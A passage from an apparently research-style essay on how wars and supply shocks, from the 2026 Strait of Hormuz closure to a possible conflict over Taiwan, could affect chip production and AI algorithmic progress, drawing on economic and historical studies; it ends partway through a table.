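Suppose that Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays $10,000 of that to its suppliers, mainly TSMC. Electricity accounts for about $330 of the $10,000, or 3.3 percent. If power prices doubled and TSMC passed on the whole increase, Nvidia's cost would rise by less than 1 percent of the selling price. Epoch AI concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold before they threatened the fabs. It cited an estimate that a year-long closure could push European gas to nearly four times its pre-war price.

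A shortage can also lead to rationing, and then a buyer's wealth may not help. Epoch AI thought that Taiwan and South Korea would cut off other businesses before their chip fabs, and that the American government might make sure Taiwan got enough gas.

The argument about helium is similar. By one estimate, chipmakers use 24 percent of the world's supply. If a third of the supply disappears and chipmakers keep buying as much as before, the amount left for other users falls from 76 percent of the original supply to about 43 percent, a cut of more than two-fifths. Hospitals and laboratories would suffer a severe loss, but fabs would still have enough helium if they could outbid other buyers and get it delivered.

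Existing data centres also seemed safe. An Nvidia H100 used about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rented for more than $15,000, so an owner would keep it running even if power became several times more expensive. American gas prices had barely moved, because the country's export terminals were already full and foreign buyers could not get more of its gas. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were more at risk, since a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could lead to some being cancelled.

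Epoch AI worried most about the Gulf itself. Iran had struck Oracle and Amazon data centres there and disrupted Amazon's services. Its Revolutionary Guard had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre being built for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than a gigawatt. The Gulf states were also an important source of money for AI companies, and they had lost much of their income from oil and gas.

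### What happened after April

The ceasefire did not reopen the strait for long. In June there were reports of a deal between the United States and Iran, and *Hormuz Is Reopening. Shipping's Old Playbook Isn't* (Morgan, 2026) was already discussing how shipowners would adapt. The deal broke down, and in July the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports (Tan, 2026, *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade*). By mid-August visible traffic was close to a standstill, according to *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 3 December it was 6 percent of its pre-war level of about 138 ships a day, according to *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026).

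Those counts exaggerate the loss of oil, because many tankers cross with their transponders off. In early October, trackers detected fewer than one tanker a day, but crude oil exports through the strait were only about 40 percent below their pre-war level, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Helium supplies did not recover in the same way. Qatar extracts helium from natural gas, and Iran had also struck a Qatari gas facility. In early November, about 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still missing, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

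When the war began, Taiwan's chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar for rare gases. They had bought nearly 88 percent of their imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). They switched suppliers within a few months. By mid-July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

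Russia introduced export controls on helium in April, and China banned helium exports in July. One economist told ABC News that China's ban took little helium off the world market because the country makes at most about 15 percent of what it uses (*China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking*, 2026). Prices rose substantially. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by over 30 percent from July (Chiang, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*, 2026).

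Some chipmakers had trouble getting helium. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, bought helium from three suppliers, one of which was rationing it. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

TSMC's results show no interruption. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, the company said it had several helium suppliers and a safety stock, and that the Taiwanese government had secured enough LNG through at least May. Finance chief Wendell Huang warned that higher prices for gases and chemicals might reduce TSMC's profits, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose the next quarter. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) attributes the rise partly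 to fuller use of the company's fabs. The third-quarter figures below come from 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | TSMC's forecast of revenue growth for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35.9 | 66.2% | above 30% |
| Second | 40.2 | 67.7% | slightly above 40% |
| Third | 46.7 | 66.4% | about 44% |

TSMC's margin slipped in the third quarter because it was shipping more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, which is still expensive to run, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). In July the company still expected to start volume production of its next process, A14, in 2028, as it had in April. By October it had brought forward the opening of its second fab in Arizona.

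Figures for the whole industry look even better, but they are weaker evidence that production grew. World chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24 percent more than in the second (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026) reported that sales in August were 144 percent higher than a year earlier. The industry did not expand its factories that much in a year, so much of the rise must have come from higher prices, and a shortage can raise prices while output falls. TSMC's fuller fabs and the continued growth in the computing power of AI chips sold are better evidence. Companies were also preparing to make more chips. They spent 45 percent more on chipmaking equipment in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the trade association SEMI (2026).

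Epoch AI's forecast for chip production therefore held for the eight months to December, during which the strait stayed closed, as the forecast had assumed. Production might have grown faster without the war, but a large loss is unlikely because TSMC beat the expectations it had announced after the fighting began.

Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres. World chip sales could therefore boom even if every project there stopped, so the forecast for the region needs a different test. The danger to those projects lasted. In the week to 5 October there were nine attacks on tankers in the strait, the most in any week of the war.

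### How supply recovers, and when it would not

Stocks help first, because a company can use them the same day. If a company holds *s* months of normal use and loses a fraction *f* of its supply, the stock lasts *s*/*f* months. Production continues without a break if *s*/*f* is greater than *T*, the number of months needed to find a replacement. A chipmaker that held three months of neon in 2022 and lost half its supply had six months to certify a new source, while a carmaker with five days of chips in 2021 had hardly any time.

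Stocks therefore fail when the loss is nearly total or the replacement takes years. Some materials are also hard to store. Liquid helium slowly boils away, and a shipping container can hold it for only weeks. The United States used to keep a large underground helium reserve in Texas, but it completed the sale to a private gas company in 2024, two years before the war, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

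Users usually adapt to a shortage by using less of the material rather than replacing it. Laser makers cut their use of neon after 2014, and hospitals can modify their scanners to recycle helium. Such changes take months or years of engineering, so they help most in the next crisis. Some uses have no practical substitute. Physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon could replace helium in cooling chips but might cost 10,000 times as much.

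Rival suppliers kept neon available in 2022 and helium in 2026. They can do this only if they have spare capacity and do not depend on whatever has failed. In 2021 the other fabs were full when the storm and the fire came, so the accidents did far more damage than they would have with spare capacity elsewhere. Switching suppliers can also leave the buyer as dependent as before. Taiwan replaced Qatar with the United States as its helium source, and Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warned of the danger of relying so heavily on the new source.

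High margins let chipmakers outbid other buyers for a scarce material. This protected AI chips in 2026 and server disks in 2011, while makers of car chips and cheap computers faced shortages. Outbidding works only if less profitable buyers use enough of the material. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, so world supply could fall by two-thirds and they could in principle still buy enough. Laser-grade neon has few other buyers for them to outbid.

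Profit margins can also shrink sharply. TSMC's operating margin was about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026, during an AI boom, but about 3 percent in the first quarter of 2009. If electricity had cost 3 percent of revenue then too, a doubling of its price would have wiped out the profit. A closure of the strait during a financial crash would be much more dangerous than either shock alone, because companies would face higher bills just as they ran out of money to pay them. Epoch AI's forecast assumed there would be no wider war or severe slump.

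Governments can give fabs priority for electricity, lend money or release reserves. They can also make a shortage worse for everyone else by restricting exports, as Russia did with neon in 2022 and with helium in 2026. China's export ban was harmless because it had little to export. The same decision by the United States, the world's largest helium producer, would now hit Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. Giving fabs priority is of little use if there is almost nothing to share out, as might happen on an island under blockade.

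Most of these shocks left the fabs and their engineers unharmed. The Thai floods came closest to destroying the factories themselves, but Western Digital could still clean the buildings, repair some of the machines and order more from suppliers who were still in business. A leading-edge fab is far harder to replace than a disk factory. TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Rebuilding fabs for a process that engineers already know would be quicker but would still take years.

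If Taiwan's fabs were lost, *f* for the most advanced chips would be close to one and *T* would be several years, so customers would need several years' worth of chips in storage to carry on as before. In mid-2026 TSMC held 87 days of inventory, much of it unfinished wafers inside the fabs.

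## Software and scientific knowledge in times of crisis

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs and buyers used up their stocks of chips, AI developers could still look for methods that need less computation. By most estimates, better methods have improved AI faster in recent years than cheaper hardware has. How long a loss of chips would delay AI therefore depends on whether software can advance without new hardware.

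### Measuring progress in software

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress against a fixed result, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a small language model fastest on eight Nvidia H100 chips, stopping when its loss on a standard collection of web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. At 3.28, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about one in 27. The chips, the text and the target stay the same, so a faster run has to come from a better method.

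In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach found that contestants training a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, saved nearly all of their time by doing fewer operations rather than by keeping the chips busier. He estimated the gain since GPT-2 at about 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6 times a year. Counting better training text would raise it to roughly 300-fold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated that training time fell 700-fold over the same years, or about 2.5 times a year. Some of the contestants' methods probably work only on models this small.

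Older studies covered a wider range of software. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at problems such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers, and found that better methods had usually contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half had hardly improved, while 14 percent had improved enough to be used in entirely new ways. Decades without progress are therefore normal for many computing problems, even in peacetime.

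*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation language models needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Newer estimates disagree even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale and compares models that reached the same level with different amounts of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews this work and gives a best guess for all stages of training. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) averages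 four estimates, giving the most weight to the cost of running models.

| Source | What it covers | Improvement per year | Time for the computation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training one small model on fixed text | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training, 2012–23 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
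| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | about 3 times | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training | 6 times | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, best guess | 10 times | 4 months |
| MIRI | Training, cheapest model at each level | 60 times | 2 months |

One reason for the spread is that companies rarely publish how much computation their recent models took. Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the training computation, but the 3 percent excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore makes catching up look as if it takes very little computation. It would be less useful for advancing the frontier in a crisis, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

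Sherry and Thompson's histories begin in the 1940s and the language-model data in 2012, so no measured software trend covers a world war. Scattered examples show how political division affected mathematical methods. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich in Leningrad worked out the basis of linear programming, a way of finding the best use of limited resources. George Dantzig developed it again for the US Air Force in 1947 because Kantorovich's work was still almost unknown in the West. The history of science is the nearest substitute that offers systematic evidence about war and ideas.

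### Scientists cut off from each other

The First World War split the leading scientific countries into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the break in scientific contact partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists prolonged the break after the armistice by organising a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues, which officially ended only in 1926.

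To find out whether this harmed research, the three economists combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemists, with scientists in fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

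The war disrupted science in many other ways, but these do not seem to explain the result. It held up when the economists allowed for separate yearly changes in each field within each camp, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. Obituaries showed no unusual number of deaths among the scientists who had relied on foreign work. The share of citations going to the other camp's recent research fell by about 85 percent, apparently because scientists had not seen it. If they had simply been refusing to cite the enemy, citations to its prewar research would also have fallen disproportionately, and they did not.

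Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The number of papers published also fell far more among the most productive scientists than among their colleagues.

The 30 percent figure is a difference between two groups, so it does not measure how much the war slowed science as a whole. If isolation and war work had hurt both groups equally, the difference would have been zero. Still, the figure shows that losing contact can reduce research even in laboratories far from the fighting, and that the effect can last for years after the war.

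AI research also depends heavily on a small number of leading groups, but its results spread much faster. Anyone with an internet connection can download a paper or a program in seconds. A delay like the one at Harvard would now require governments to cut off the networks or, more likely, companies to stop sharing their work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its data and methods secret, or develop methods that work only with its own models and hardware. At Tadepalli's rate of progress, a laboratory that learned of every improvement 500 days late would need about 3.5 times as much computation as the leaders to get the same result.

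### Losing people and losing buildings

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. Neither the government nor the bomber crews chose departments for the quality of their research, so Waldinger (2016) could compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings in *Bombs, brains, and science*.

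Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05. A standard deviation here is a typical difference between departments. Bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage.

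A war that spared programmers could still set software back, even if people matter more than equipment. A mathematician in 1945 needed little more than a desk and a library, and even most laboratory equipment was cheap compared with an AI data centre. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and lasting fall in output. An AI laboratory's chips are specialised equipment, and it could not replace them quickly if the fabs that made them were gone.

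Waldinger found that German departments suffered when they lost scientists, but the damage to those departments overstates the damage to the world's research frontier, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Richard Courant, whom the Nazis removed from Göttingen, built up a leading institute of mathematics in New York, so the United States gained part of what Germany lost. If a war killed the same number of leading researchers, no other country would gain them.

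### Whether software needs new chips

If software advanced independently of hardware, the loss of new chips would be fairly easy to absorb. The computing power AI developers get per dollar has been growing about 1.33-fold a year, and the efficiency of their methods grows about 2.5-fold a year on Tadepalli's average. Together these gains come to about 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months. If computing power per dollar stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen only to nine months.

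The first reason to expect this is that software is easy to copy. A bomb that destroys one copy of a program leaves the others intact, and a new method can improve every machine already in use. The speedrun contestants made their gains on eight chips. Large laboratories also use most of their research computing for work other than training the final versions of their models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If deliveries of new chips stopped, laboratories could keep running experiments on the chips they already had until those wore out.

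The opposing case is that many improvements become valuable, or even visible, only when developers use a great deal of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by rebuilding older language models. They undid recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings gives an expected combined gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain was 7.9 times.

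Another experiment compared two language model designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, at different sizes. The older LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the words to one another at once, and nearly all leading language models now use some version of it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

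The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates as they grow. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C⁻ᵃ for the old method and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where C is the computation used and b is larger than a. To match the old method, the new one needs an amount of computation proportional to C^(a/b). The saving is therefore proportional to

C ÷ C^(a/b) = C^(1 − a/b)

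which grows with C. If a/b were 0.7, a thousandfold increase in computation would make the saving about eight times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the scale of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Both changes help more at larger scales, and together they account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The paper concludes that limits on computing, including problems with chip supply, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

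Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to examine what would have happened if computation had not grown. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied with growing computation, but only 155-fold with each training run fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 9 months in the first case and every 18 months in the second. The revised total of 3,360-fold lengthens the first figure to 11 months, so the slowdown is smaller if the 155-fold estimate still holds. If a stop in hardware progress halved the pace of software progress, as in the earlier version, what developers can do for a dollar would grow only about 1.6-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The 155-fold gain also came almost entirely from the Transformer, and a comparable invention may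 not arrive during a chip shortage.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Epoch AI objects that the experiments were very small and that extrapolating from them to the frontier spans about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which better training data may explain. If most progress comes from data, developers might keep improving models on the machines they have, though some improvements in data may also depend on scale.

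Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest this was because laboratories expected more computing power each year and looked for methods that would make good use of it. If laboratories expected no more chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit the existing ones. Nobody has tested how much they would find, because computing power has grown throughout the history of AI research.

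It is just as uncertain whether more researchers could make up for a lack of chips. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how easily laboratories can replace computing with people. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that people can replace computing fairly easily. When they measured computing by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would not help without extra experiments. A stop in chip deliveries might be less harmful than the second result suggests, because the largest training runs would stop growing too and the same chips could still run the same number of frontier experiments.

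Even a constant number of experiments might bring much slower progress, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year while efficiency grew about 2.5-fold. If extra people were useless without extra chips, research effort would stay constant, and in his model efficiency after t years would be about (1 + 0.86t)^1.07 times its starting level, where 0.86 is the old logarithmic growth rate of staff and 1.07 is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of staff. The formula assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to effort, and leaves out any help from AI. Efficiency would rise 11-fold over ten years, compared with roughly 10,000-fold at the old rate. If people could replace chips, laboratories could keep more of the old rate by continuing to hire.

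Researchers might quickly recover some of the lost progress once chips became available again. Forethought argues that improvements which depend on scale become more obvious as computing power grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it. The first large machines built after a pause in hardware could therefore bring a burst of discoveries. This would be a reason to expect software to "snap back" as Kurzweil describes for the economy, provided that researchers stayed in the field while they waited.

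### When AI does part of the research

By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but there are signs of more substantial help. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding work on 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

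As methods improve, the same machines can run more automated researchers, who may then improve the methods further, and this could make software less dependent on new chips. Tadepalli found that such a loop made progress accelerate in 49 percent of his simulations, with no growth in chips or human staff. But his model leaves out the main reason to expect a chip shortage to slow software progress, which is the computing needed for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made research 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports, which probably exaggerate the benefit, imply about 9 percent. At that rate, progress would slow if chips and staff stopped growing, though the benefit per point has been rising.

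The same change makes research more vulnerable to the loss of existing machines. Waldinger could separate the effect of losing scientists from that of losing buildings because a German physicist could still think after bombs had destroyed his laboratory. An AI system that writes code or plans experiments stops working when its data centre loses power. Its developers may have copies elsewhere, but they need spare chips to run them, and experiments and paying customers compete for the same chips. Programmers could go back to writing everything themselves, as they did a few years ago, but they would lose much of their help just when they most needed methods that use less computation.

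## A war over Taiwan

A Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut the world off from most of its leading-edge chips within weeks, even if governments, universities and power stations in the United States, Europe and most of Asia kept working. This is the most discussed way a war could slow computing because it would not require a general collapse. China claims the island, which has governed itself since 1949, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The headquarters of the chipmaker TSMC, in Hsinchu, is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, whereas in the Second World War an ocean separated the leading computer laboratories from the bombers.

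### Taiwan's share of the best chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production vary with the definition of "advanced". A broader definition includes more of Samsung's and Intel's factories, which lowers Taiwan's share. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan has 62 percent of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. The Council on Foreign Relations says TSMC makes about 90 percent of the leading-edge chips used for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put Taiwan's share at 97 percent at Davos in January 2026, which World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* describes as a slight overstatement. For AI, the higher figures are closer to the truth, since Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their best chips.

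Taiwan also does most of the packaging of AI chips. A finished AI chip combines one or more processors with stacks of memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or the American company Micron. TSMC joins them on a shared base using a method called CoWoS, and nearly all of its capacity for this is in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ranks memory and packaging as equal in importance to the processor. A fab abroad is therefore not enough to produce finished AI chips without Taiwan. The processors that TSMC began making for Nvidia in Arizona in 2025 had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, and the packaging company Amkor did not expect its Arizona plant to start production until 2028.

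TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips since the end of 2024. In October 2026 the second had not yet opened, though the company had brought the date forward. TechSpot reports that TSMC, under pressure from the Trump administration, has agreed to add four more fabs by 2028 to the three it had already promised. The projects abroad have gone better than many people expected. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) reported in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that the American, Japanese and German ventures were all producing wafers after five years. But TSMC expects even the completed Arizona site to hold only about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes.

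Intel and Samsung are the only other companies near the frontier. Intel put its first processors made with its 18A process on sale in January 2026, and Samsung was by then making phone chips with a 2-nanometre process in South Korea and preparing a fab in Texas. Neither could take over TSMC's orders without much of each chip being redesigned, because a chip's layout depends on the process used to make it. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that Intel's logic chips are not direct substitutes for TSMC's in a shortage. Samsung's main fabs are also close to Taiwan, in South Korea, and Bloomberg Economics expects that country to lose 23 percent of its economic output in the first year of a war over Taiwan.

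Chipmaking should become less concentrated in Taiwan if companies build the fabs they have announced. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected that the United States would triple its total fab capacity between 2022 and 2032, and that Europe and Japan would also have leading-edge fabs by then. A war in 2032 might therefore do much less damage to computing than one in 2027.

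### What a Taiwanese fab has to import

Taiwan's fabs cannot run without imports. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) found more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region had about 65 percent or more of the world market. The Dutch company ASML is practically the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Japanese companies have over 90 percent of the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. American companies lead in equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip.

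Some of the materials are just as hard to replace. One gas, C₄F₆, etches certain memory chips and advanced logic chips about 30 percent faster than the nearest alternative. In 2019 the three largest suppliers, in Japan, Russia and South Korea, had 88 percent of the market. Once engineers have calibrated a fab to use C₄F₆, they cannot switch to another gas. The helium shortage of 2026 was easier to handle, because ships could still bring helium from elsewhere.

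Advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them, Yadav and Reason write in a study of how Taiwan might keep China from taking control of its fabs. ASML stations its own engineers beside TSMC's fabs. A military occupation could therefore stop production without damaging any buildings.

### A conflict of a few weeks

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is based on two imagined conflicts between 2026 and 2030. In the smaller one, Chinese ships and aircraft surround Taiwan and try to control traffic to its main ports. American warships escort merchant vessels through. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die, and after several weeks both sides back down. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that even a limited escalation would cost at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

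Such a conflict could leave the fabs undamaged. Some idea of its effect on chipmaking comes from the September 1999 earthquake, which cut power to Hsinchu's science park for six days. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association report that memory chip prices tripled. World production recovered, and the long-run fall in the cost of computing continued. A few weeks without shipments from Taiwan would do much more harm today, but the lasting delay to progress in computing would probably be only months.

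The cost could jump suddenly, though. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, who wrote the chapter on China's economy for Greitens and colleagues, expect investors to tolerate considerable escalation because they assume that nobody wants a ruinous war, then to sell all at once when war looks inevitable. Chip companies and AI developers raise money in the same markets, so a crisis could interrupt the construction of new fabs even if it damaged no existing ones.

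### A blockade

A blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting chips and from importing fuel and materials. Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long blockade and found that world output would be 5.3 percent lower, or about $5.9 trillion at the ratio of dollars to percent in its estimate for a war. Taiwan would lose 12.5 percent of its output, China 8.9 percent and the United States 3.2 percent. Bloomberg assumed that production outside Taiwan would fall by 60 percent for smartphones and other advanced electronics, and by 30 percent for cars and household electronics, because factories cannot finish a product if they lack even one essential chip.

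A full year is a simplifying assumption. Bloomberg Economics thinks a real blockade would probably end much sooner, either because somebody broke it or because China found it too costly. But a blockade of more than three months could halt the fabs, according to the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, because some of their chemicals and gases expire. Electricity might fail earlier, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about 11 days' worth of natural gas. The government could reserve power from coal plants for the fabs, but only by taking it from homes, hospitals or the army.

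If the fabs were undamaged, exports could restart within months of the blockade's end, according to Bloomberg Economics. The lasting delay would then roughly equal the shutdown plus those months. DIGITIMES expects Taiwan's makers of older chips to lose many customers to foreign rivals, while buyers of the most advanced chips would have few other suppliers.

### A war that destroys the fabs

The larger conflict in Greitens and colleagues' study begins with Chinese missile strikes and landings on Taiwan. American and Taiwanese forces attack the ships that carry supplies across the strait, and Chinese forces withdraw after several months. China loses about 100,000 people, and Taiwan suffers about 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties. Such a war could easily cripple Taiwan's chip industry even though the invasion fails.

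Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. It thinks the fighting would plausibly last a few months but calculates the effects over a year.

| Fall in output in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |

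The figure for Taiwan in a war is an assumption based on other modern conflicts. In the model, the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific region and neither side uses nuclear weapons. Lien Hsien-ming, the head of a Taiwanese economic think tank, gave a similar range of 6 to 10 percent for the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection*. Bloomberg Economics calculates that the loss would exceed 15 percent if every factory that uses chips had to stop.

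These estimates are of little use for judging the delay to computing, because they cover only one year. A blockaded fab would deliver no more chips in that year than a ruined one, and the difference between them would appear mainly from the second year on. The war costs more than the blockade in the model because China stops exporting its own chips, trade between the two sides collapses, ships avoid a much larger area and financial markets fall further.

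A war could disable Taiwan's fabs even if no bombs hit them. Bloomberg Economics mentions cyberattacks, severed power supplies and engineers staying home during a siege. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own fabs, but find it more believable that engineers would quietly sabotage them by contaminating the mirrors in the EUV machines or altering the masks that carry chip patterns. Key staff might also escape to Japan or South Korea, although nobody could evacuate all of TSMC's 73,000 employees.

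China might hope to capture the industry and run it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a strategy game in which competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize TSMC's factories in about a third of the later sessions. This set Western AI companies back considerably, and sometimes helped China when it got the factories working again. Players can assume that a captured factory works, but a real one would need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese engineers willing to cooperate, so China would probably gain little for years.

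### Twenty months or fifteen years

Published estimates of the delay to chipmaking range from 20 months to 15 years. The lowest appears in an online essay, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which cites an unnamed report for how long other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. The essay gives no assumptions for the figure, but matching TSMC's technology is a more modest goal than replacing its output, since a company can match its best process while making a tenth as many chips.

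The highest estimate is in the introduction to a 2022 podcast transcript, ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* It predicts that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for "perhaps 15 years", and replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars. It explains that companies would need years to build fabs and tools, and decades to regain the engineering knowledge, but it gives no calculation for the 15-year estimate.

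In the interview, Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, calls "a few years" an optimistic time for building replacement fabs. Without Taiwanese engineers, he says, the new fabs would at first produce too many defective chips, because TSMC keeps much of its knowledge secret. He therefore thinks the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind. His fellow guest Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy, expects some of the experts working in Taiwan to leave and work at fabs elsewhere, which would shorten the delay.

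| Source | Loss it assumes | Recovery it measures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
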